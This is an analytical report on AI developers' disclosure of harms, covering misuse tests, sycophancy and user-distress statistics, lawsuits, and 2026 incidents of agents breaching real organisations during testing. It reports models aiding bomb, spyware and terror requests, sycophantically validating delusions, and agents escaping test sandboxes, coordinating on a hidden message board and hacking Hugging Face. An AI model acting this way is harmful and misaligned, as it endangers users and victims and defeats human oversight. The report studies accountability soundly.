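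GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with requests for drug recipes, bomb recipes, spyware and plans for terrorist attacks on sporting events. A direct request was usually enough once a system prompt had encouraged them to help. Opus 4 complied with many of the same requests, but it gave less help and needed more elaborate pretexts. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, were more cautious.

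In one conversation with a simulated financial professional, GPT-4.1 recommended leveraged funds and cryptocurrency for a 68-year-old widow who had expressed concern about volatility. It calculated that this would raise annual fees from about 0.97 percent to between 2.6 and 3.2 percent. Strauss and his co-authors criticize company disclosures for omitting harm done for profit. Here a developer reported such a case, although it was simulated and involved a competitor's model.

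The exercise also produced less favourable results for Anthropic's own model than the company had published in May. Anthropic had reported "no serious sycophancy" in Opus 4 after tests that included simulated users with manic or delusional personas. In August, Bowman and colleagues found that all the models sometimes validated the decisions of users who seemed delusional, Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 especially often. A model would typically push back at first and suggest that the user seek help, then become encouraging a few turns after the user ignored the advice. The two sets of tests used different conversations, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The discrepancy still shows how much a reassuring finding in a system card can depend on the developer's choice of test.

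Bowman and colleagues weren't acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but they were somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy with every model except o3. This was the second time in about three months that Anthropic's researchers had publicly expressed more concern about ordinary failings than exotic ones.

These results don't measure how much harm real products cause, and they may not apply to ChatGPT or the Claude app, which neither company tested. Bowman and colleagues also warn that only clear differences between models are informative, because the absolute scores depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

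OpenAI's half was more favourable to Anthropic in some respects. According to Çıtak (2025), in *Anthropic review flags misuse risks in OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-4.1*, it found Claude models strong at refusals and at respecting the order of priority among instructions, with some trade-offs. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time of publication, and OpenAI (2025) pointed to the new model's "substantial improvements" on sycophancy. The findings about these older models were therefore easier to publish than findings about its newest model would have been. IBTimes UK still covered them, in *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* …, and put help with terror attacks ahead of blackmail in the headline.

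### System cards in 2026

Developers now report harmful compliance fairly routinely, including when it gets worse. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on the model's launch day in September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the model gave harmless responses slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the safeguards used in production, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI has made similar admissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted those models' refusals of high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", and credits the company with saying so plainly.

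After the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI promised in 2025 to explain the limitations of even minor updates. On 29 October 2026, it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model used by free ChatGPT accounts, aiming to make its answers shorter and less flattering. In keeping with its promise, it published an addendum to the system card. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures and scored lower on the company's health tests.

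| Test (higher is better) | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The 3.05-point fall on MentalHealthBench is probably real. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new score. If the old score was about as uncertain, the fall is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, and chance alone would seldom produce a fall that large.

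OpenAI gave figures for the downsides of the change, but its release note contained no comparative results on flattery, according to Mixed, a site that covers AI, as cited by Infobae. Users can see that the answers are about 12 percent shorter, but they have to rely on the company's claim that the model flatters them less. Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans kept their main model.

Outside researchers have tried to measure sycophancy in released models, and their figures vary with what they count. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that found sycophancy in 58 percent of test exchanges about mathematics and medicine. That figure includes cases in which the model gave in to a user who was right. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* cites a 2026 study in the journal *Science* in which 11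 models sided with the user in personal dilemmas 49 percent more often than people did. The flattering answers made participants more convinced that they were right. Participants also preferred those answers, which helps to explain why HH did so well in its A/B test.

However, Iyer also describes an experiment in which a chatbot instructed to validate people made their political opinions more extreme, but the same chatbot had no significant effect without that instruction. Sycophancy may still be getting worse across the industry. Vladimir Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine TechInsider (2026), reports on a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger.

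### Failures at xAI, Google and Meta

xAI's Grok has had several public failures. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised within days and quoted the instructions it held responsible, which had told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and keep the reply engaging. On this account Grok had echoed extremist users, a fault closely related to sycophancy. xAI named the cause more precisely than OpenAI had, and it also said how long the faulty code had been live: 16 hours.

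After Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza in May 2024, the company said it had found content policy violations in fewer than one in seven million queries that produced a summary. The denominator is clear, but bad advice about pizza doesn't necessarily violate a content policy, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the summaries were wrong. Meta's best-known case became public in August 2025, when Reuters obtained leaked internal guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages.

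Grok is also a rare case in which outsiders could estimate harmful compliance in real use, because Grok, unlike ChatGPT, posts its answers on a public site, X. In January 2026, after users had asked Grok to undress people in photographs, the Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled the images Grok had posted and estimated that about three million sexualised images had appeared in 11 days.

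## Emotional dependence and distress among users

Unlike the images Grok posted on X, conversations about loneliness, delusions or suicide are private, so outsiders can't count them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several studies of such conversations since March 2025. Developers do sometimes report on the troubles of ordinary customers, then, but most of these studies measure how users feel or behave rather than how often the product made those troubles worse.

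### The OpenAI–MIT studies

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two parallel studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both.

In the first study, OpenAI ran 25 automated classifiers over more than 3 million of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and no human read them. Each classifier used a language model to answer one question, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. The study concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because the researchers expected speech to draw out more emotion than text. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day. They also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 replies.

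Even among about 6,000 power users, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Only the top tenth regularly showed signs of emotional involvement, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would therefore hide the people most likely to be in trouble.

The study's design couldn't show what share of ChatGPT's users depend on it emotionally, because power users and voice conversations are not typical. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations.

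The second study was a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days; 981 finished. Each person was assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

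Participants finished the month less lonely on average but also socialised less. Those who spent the most time using ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less than the others, and they became more dependent on it. Once the researchers adjusted for time spent, people using either voice reported less loneliness and dependence than people using text.

The trial is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's effect on people than its size suggests. Every group used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group of non-users, and the average changes over the month may have had other causes. Participants also chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Phang and colleagues did find that participants who began the study lonelier showed more emotional cues in their conversations. Heavy use could be a result of loneliness, a cause of it, or both.

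OpenAI disclosed this research well. It registered the trial's questions in advance, published the classifiers' instructions, and reported an unflattering correlation between heavy use and dependence. It did this before the sycophantic GPT-4o update made the subject a public embarrassment.

### Anthropic's study of emotional use

Anthropic published *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) three months later. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called it the company's first formal acknowledgment of such use. Anthropic drew a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from free and Pro accounts and sorted them with its Clio tool to find "affective" conversations, in which a person sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay for emotional or psychological reasons.

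Anthropic found 131,484 supportive conversations with Claude, or 2.9 percent of those it examined. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1 percent. Claude resisted something the user had said or asked for in fewer than 10 percent of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive by the end, and Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring".

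That finding offers little reassurance. People often open with a problem and calm down as they talk, and Anthropic notes that their language could therefore become more positive without any help from Claude. An average also can't rule out that a small group got worse, and the OpenAI–MIT studies had already linked the concern to a small group. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't examined delusions, conspiracy theories, extreme use or emotional dependency. It counted conversations rather than following individual users, and dependence is hard to see in a single conversation. The study established that most people don't use Claude for company, but it did little to answer the critics' question about harm.

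### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) came closer to answering that question. It estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
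|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society reported the same conversions for psychosis and suicide. The three groups add up to 2.96 million people, but some users belong to more than one, so the number of different people is between 1.2 million and 2.96 million. The two suicide figures measure slightly different things, since the share of users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

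These numbers drew negative press coverage. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people were sending ChatGPT messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. OpenAI would hardly have published the numbers if it were determined to hide problems among its users.

However, the estimates cover people who express distress to ChatGPT, and many of them would have been distressed without using it. OpenAI made this point itself, writing that such symptoms are "universally present in human societies". A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal plans may be better off for doing so if the reply is good. A reader would need to know how often the replies were bad to judge how much harm the product does.

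OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in real use by 65 percent for psychosis and mania, 65 percent for suicide and self-harm, and about 80 percent for emotional reliance, but it didn't give the rates themselves. After a 65 percent cut, about one reply in 29 would still be unsatisfactory if the earlier rate was one in ten, or about one in 2,900 if it was one in a thousand. Readers can't tell from the post which is closer to the actual rate.

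OpenAI did give absolute scores for staged conversations chosen to be difficult. The new model met OpenAI's standards in 92 percent of the mental health tests, compared with 27 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. On emotional reliance, the new model scored 97 percent and the previous version 50 percent. OpenAI correctly warned that these error rates don't represent ordinary use. Still, two months earlier it had described GPT-5 as a meaningful improvement on GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, and that version then failed nearly three quarters of the harder mental health tests.

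The standards involve judgment. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and when they rated the same replies, they agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time.

### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI cautioned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in measurement have large effects when an event is this rare. This sensitivity comes from two properties of any detection system: recall, the share of real cases it finds, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. Tuning a system to find more real cases usually produces more false alarms.

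In an invented example, 1,000 people in a group of a million are truly in crisis, a rate of 0.1 percent. The table shows the results that three versions of a classifier would produce for this group.

| Version | Recall | False alarms among everyone else | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Reported rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 100 | 0.06% | 83% |
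| Middling | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 0.18% | 44% |
| Loose | 90% | 0.2% | 900 | 1,998 | 0.29% | 31% |

Even the loose version correctly classifies 99.8 percent of the people who are not in crisis, but it produces a rate nearly five times as high as the strict version does. For 800 million users, the strict version's rate amounts to 480,000 people and the loose version's to 2.3 million.

A developer that knows how its classifier errs can correct for this:

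true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

For the middling version, the correction gives (0.18% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%), or 0.1 percent, which is the right answer. It works only if the developer knows the false alarm rate very precisely. If the developer thought the rate was 0.15 percent instead of 0.1, it would conclude that only 0.04 percent of people were in crisis.

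OpenAI explained the trade-off between precision and recall in a footnote but gave neither figure for its own system. It also didn't say whether it had corrected the estimates. It said it had to tolerate some false positives to achieve useful recall. Those false positives suggest that the true shares could be lower than the published ones, but missed cases could make them higher.

Counting by user can also make heavy users look more troubled than light users even if they are not, because each message is another chance for a false flag. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, someone who sends ten messages a week has a 0.01 percent chance of being wrongly flagged that week, and someone who sends 500 has a chance of about 0.5 percent. Phang and colleagues acknowledged a similar bias towards false positives in long conversations and checked for it separately.

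The estimates are useful despite these problems. Even if the figure of 1.2 million is several times too high, the true number would still be hundreds of thousands of people a week. But the estimates can't support fine comparisons between companies or months unless the measuring tool stays the same.

### Anthropic's disempowerment paper

In January 2026, researchers from Anthropic, ACS Research and the University of Toronto published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead a person to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

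One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was reality distortion potential, such as Claude confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure for a large chatbot, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300 conversations.

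Claude usually agreed with a distorted belief the user already held, and seldom invented one. In one cluster of severe cases, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over dozens of exchanges as the story grew. In press reports such as CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, users describe much the same thing happening with ChatGPT. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

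To find out whether the problem was growing, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited period. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year and increased sharply around June 2025.

That was shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the paper doesn't attribute the rise to either model. The rate increased over several months, whereas a fault in a new model might be expected to appear at once. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given users fewer simple failures to complain about, so that emotional conversations made up more of the rated sample without becoming more common overall. The mix of topics also changed, but that can't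 fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within the riskiest topics too.

The most commercially significant result is that users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. This held for all three kinds of potential, and even where the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief, probably because people who have been misled don't usually know it. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs that users had acted or judged in ways that weren't their own, and these signs often included expressions of regret.

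A model trained on people's ratings will tend to give more misleading replies if people approve of them, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o. Correcting the fault may make the product less popular, at least for a while. Sharma and colleagues called this "a troubling incentive structure". It is unusual for a company's researchers to publish such a statement about its own product.

They also tested whether Anthropic's training already had this effect. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and used Anthropic's preference model to choose the best answer. A preference model predicts which reply people would favour, and developers use it to score replies in training. Choosing replies this way didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common, so the preference model didn't worsen the problem but didn't reliably reduce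 it either. The study measured approval through thumbs ratings and has no data on whether the people who approved of these conversations came back more often or kept paying.

The paper's main limitation is that it mostly measures the potential for harm, because the researchers could see what Claude wrote but usually couldn't see what the user went on to believe or do. They found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018 percent. In some of these, users had ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or sent messages that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since people rarely return to a chatbot to report the damage.

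The researchers may be too sure of the direction in which their estimate errs. They checked the model's grades against human labels and found that more than 95 percent fell within one level of the human's. That measure still counts a grade as a success if the model rates a conversation severe and a person would rate it moderate. Because fewer than one conversation in a thousand was rated severe, a small number of such errors could inflate the rate considerably.

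Anthropic's 0.076 percent also cannot be compared with OpenAI's 0.07 percent for psychosis and mania. OpenAI counted users over a week and looked for symptoms in the person, while Anthropic counted conversations and looked mostly at the chatbot's conduct. The disempowerment paper includes its classifier instructions, so OpenAI or Google could produce a comparable figure. Outsiders can run them on any transcripts they have, but not on a representative sample of any company's users.

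According to *The Decoder*, an AI trade publication, the company framed the study by stressing that the vast majority of such conversations help people.

### What lawsuits and reporters brought out

Most cases of individual users who died or lost touch with reality reached the public through their families, not through the developers.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* also alleges that OpenAI's own moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, the kind of detail that normally stays inside the company. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts could be accurate, but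 they come from one person's conversations and don't show how often the same thing happens to others.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the parents sued. The post referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and said the company had planned to share more later. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The model might correctly mention a crisis line when a user first expresses suicidal intent, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", but did not say when it learned this or how often the safeguards failed. It published the weekly estimates two months after the lawsuit.

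Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. By October 2026, at least 13 suits involved alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The Journal connected at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting with long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, although some of the cases also involved other companies' models. These connections don't establish that the chatbot caused a death. Courts haven't settled the question, and people in severe distress may use a chatbot heavily and come to harm for other reasons.

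Some cases surface almost by accident. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her closest friend and her therapist didn't know she was suicidal, but she had confided in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist named Harry. Her family learned of this months later, when the friend asked to look at her laptop and found a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages. If the friend hadn't looked, nobody outside OpenAI could have known the conversation existed. Her parents decided not to sue.

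Researchers have begun to assemble such records without the companies' help. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals from 31 countries. The accounts involve all the major chatbots, but most involve ChatGPT. The project's founder estimates that only about 5 percent of these conversations began with someone looking for therapy. Mills Rodrigo also describes two preprints that analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people and found that the user often started the delusion and the chatbot kept it going.

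These sources show in detail how a conversation goes wrong over weeks, which the developers' classifiers can't do because they read one conversation at a time. But people submit a record because something terrible has happened, so even a large number of records can't show how common the problem is, which the developers' studies are better able to measure. ChatGPT's large share of the cases may reflect a worse model, or only its much larger number of users. Telling which would require rates from every developer.

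### Has anyone repeated the count?

Steven Adler objected in an October 2025 New York Times essay, *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About 'Erotica'*, that OpenAI had published its estimates without rates from earlier months, so readers couldn't tell whether things were improving. He wanted the company to report such figures on a regular schedule, as some social media companies do in their transparency reports.

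The strongest point in Adler's favour is that a company that deletes old conversations, as Anthropic does, can't measure how common distress was in an earlier year unless it counted cases at the time. This is why Sharma and colleagues had to rely on rated conversations for their trend.

OpenAI expects to keep improving its classifiers and reasonably warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones", but this problem is manageable. Whenever the company changes its classifier, it could run the old and new versions on the same sample and publish both results, so that readers can see how much of a change in the figures comes from the classifier. Publishing on a regular schedule would also create a risk, since a company under pressure to show progress could make its classifier stricter so that it counts fewer cases. Outside checks on precision and recall would guard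 against that.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have repeated the October 2025 estimates for its users as a whole. In August 2026, NPR was still using the 0.15 percent figure for suicidal planning, which it multiplied by a newer total of 900 million weekly users to get more than 1.35 million people. That calculation assumes the rate hadn't changed in ten months, which a second estimate would test. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). Because that report covers only one age group, it can't show whether distress has become more or less common among other users.

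OpenAI has been more willing to publish new test results. According to Digital Trends, the company says newer models followed safety policies in about 99 percent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. Outside tests support at least the claim of improvement. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. ChatGPT has therefore probably become safer for vulnerable people, but these results don't show how many of them still receive a bad reply in an ordinary week.

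Anthropic examined its production data again in April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*. Researchers started with a million conversations, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found that roughly 6 percent asked what the user should do about some part of their life. Claude responded sycophantically in 9 percent of those conversations. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality.

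Anthropic measured how often Claude was sycophantic in ordinary use, a rate OpenAI never supplied for the GPT-4o update. It also offered pushback from users as an explanation. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9 percent where the user didn't, and people pushed back most often when discussing relationships. Anthropic used these patterns to write training examples, and reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. That comparison was deliberately hard because it used real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, so the improvement in everyday use could be larger or smaller. A Claude model did all the grading. The study gave no new figures for delusion, distress or dependence, so it did not update the trend reported in the disempowerment paper.

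### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the lawsuits, is no longer available in ChatGPT. OpenAI first removed it in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers within days because users protested. Some described the loss as they might describe losing a friend. OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026.

OpenAI attributed the second decision mainly to low demand, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people, and those who had made an effort to keep an older, warmer model were probably more attached to it than most. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the change as routine and gave no estimate of harm from the model.

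The October 2025 estimates covered all ChatGPT users together, so they can't show whether signs of delusion or attachment were more common among people talking to GPT-4o. OpenAI did report that clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations. This is good evidence that the older model was worse, and OpenAI published it while still selling access to that model.

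### Google, Meta and Character.AI

Most of the figures on emotional distress and dependence among AI users come from two companies. Any comparable estimates from Google, Meta or Character.AI have played little part in the debate. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the general lack of knowledge on deliberate secrecy by large technology companies. Google says Gemini has more than 750 million users, so even if the rate of distress or dependence were well below ChatGPT's, many people would be affected.

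Most of what the public knows about Meta and Character.AI in this area has come from reporters and plaintiffs. In one widely reported case, a 76-year-old retiree died after setting out for New York City to visit a chatbot persona that Meta had created. Character.AI's product is built for companionship, which makes up a tiny part of Claude's use. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, after several families had sued. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle a number of those suits. Settling compensates the families but also prevents trials that could have made the company's internal records public.

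Rates from Claude or ChatGPT can't substitute for the missing rates from products designed for roleplay and companionship. Anthropic warned in both 2025 and 2026 that its results might not apply to other products, especially these. The companies that make them have contributed the least to measuring emotional reliance, although they have the most reason to expect it among their users.

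## Real break-ins by AI agents under test in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations during testing or training. Unlike a private conversation with a chatbot, a break-in can leave traces on the victim's computers. Outsiders can use these traces to partly reconstruct when each developer could have reported the break-in, and compare that with when it did.

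Earlier evidence that an agent might harm people to reach its goal came largely from invented scenarios, such as the one in the blackmail study, which harmed no one. A developer that reports a real break-in gives evidence to regulators and the victim's lawyers, and gives business customers a reason to doubt its security. If developers are candid about this danger only while it is hypothetical, their reports on the 2026 break-ins should be slower and less detailed than their earlier ones.

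### Who spoke first, and when

| Developer and target | Break-in | Developer's discovery | Developer's disclosure | First to speak publicly | Delay from break-in | Delay from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 8 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 13–17 weeks for the earliest | 6 days |
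| Meta: one company | Not given | Not given | 5 August | The Information | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google: three companies | May | July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal | 16–20 weeks | 7–11 weeks |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September, to the government | Unclear | 12 weeks | Unclear |

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment and got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the intrusion ended. At that point, the company knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose model the agent used.

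On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI staff had found while investigating strange activity on their network. Hugging Face had already revoked credentials from the same set because of the attack. OpenAI found out this way that it was responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

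OpenAI went public the next day, which is fast, but the delay could also be measured from earlier signs listed in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

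These events show that OpenAI had evidence of agents escaping their limits for weeks before it said anything in public. Counted from the June alert, the delay was 24 days. None of the events was the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't show that OpenAI hid that attack.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations during exercises that the models' instructions described as simulations. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, had found all three cases by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

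Anthropic's disclosure is the hardest case for the critics to explain, because no victim had complained and the company could probably have fixed the problem and kept quiet. Its description of the review as "proactive" is a little generous. The review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which itself followed one by a victim, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed the earliest incident for about three months.

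Meta spoke publicly about its model's break-in only after the press had the story. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, written for The Information, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered a company's systems and, according to one source, changed them. Meta confirmed the break-in on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), the same week it launched a coding agent for businesses.

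Google waited the longest to disclose break-ins by its model. Gemini gained access to protected systems at three companies during a test in May. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, relays the Wall Street Journal's finding that Google knew by July and said nothing until the newspaper asked. Google said the hacks didn't warrant disclosure because Gemini had done the companies no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

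One of Anthropic's three incidents was very similar to Google's. An unreleased Claude model broke into a company's systems, worked out that the company was real and stopped by itself. Anthropic told the company and the public within a week of finding out. Google could have disclosed its incident too, but chose not to. By August it had also seen three competitors disclose incidents of their own.

The Medicare case is the least well documented. The breach of the Australian health insurer's portal reportedly happened on 18 June, and the government reportedly received notice on 10 September. A notice to a government is also less open than a public report. Willison quotes a New York Times dispatch from the Australian parliament in October, in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had since added monitoring to allow "immediate intervention" by staff.

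The cases are linked by Irregular, an outside cybersecurity testing firm that worked on the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents and behind another that OpenAI disclosed on 5 August. Once Anthropic had described the fault in public, Irregular's other clients had reason to expect questions. Some of the candour in early August may therefore have come from a belief that the news would get out anyway, though Google kept quiet for another six weeks.

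From 25 to 28 July, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing targeted real people and organisations, without success. The institute, which has no products to sell, published a technical paper on 5 August, eight days after the last attempt. Its speed is a useful benchmark for AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic reported about as quickly once they understood what had happened, but Google was far slower.

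### How much the reports contain

OpenAI's first account was thin and somewhat promotional. OpenAI (2026) titled it *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which makes a break-in sound like a joint project. The post described the models' cyber capabilities as "state-of-the-art" and invited security teams to apply for access. Readers who think fear helps sell AI could fairly cite those passages. But the post also named a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, among those involved, when OpenAI could have said only "internal models".

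A week later OpenAI said that the other model, which it had first called a "pre-release model", was a research prototype it had never planned to release. The new wording also distanced the attack from future products.

The technical report of 26 August is much fuller, with 37 pages covering events from May onwards, including the missed warnings and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it less technical than the post-mortem published about a month earlier, which was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. She also noted that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents. This omission matters because the prompt would help outsiders judge how far the instructions had encouraged the behaviour.

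Forlini also missed the agents' messages to one another, but OpenAI printed several the same day in a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The post also reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, which suggests that much of the misconduct came from agents facing tasks they couldn't solve.

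The post's most damaging admission is that OpenAI already had a system that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs but not on this test. The company estimated that the version it was running by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A victim's lawyer could cite this as strong evidence that the attack was preventable.

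### The outside review

OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate, which none of the developers had done after the product failures of 2025. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

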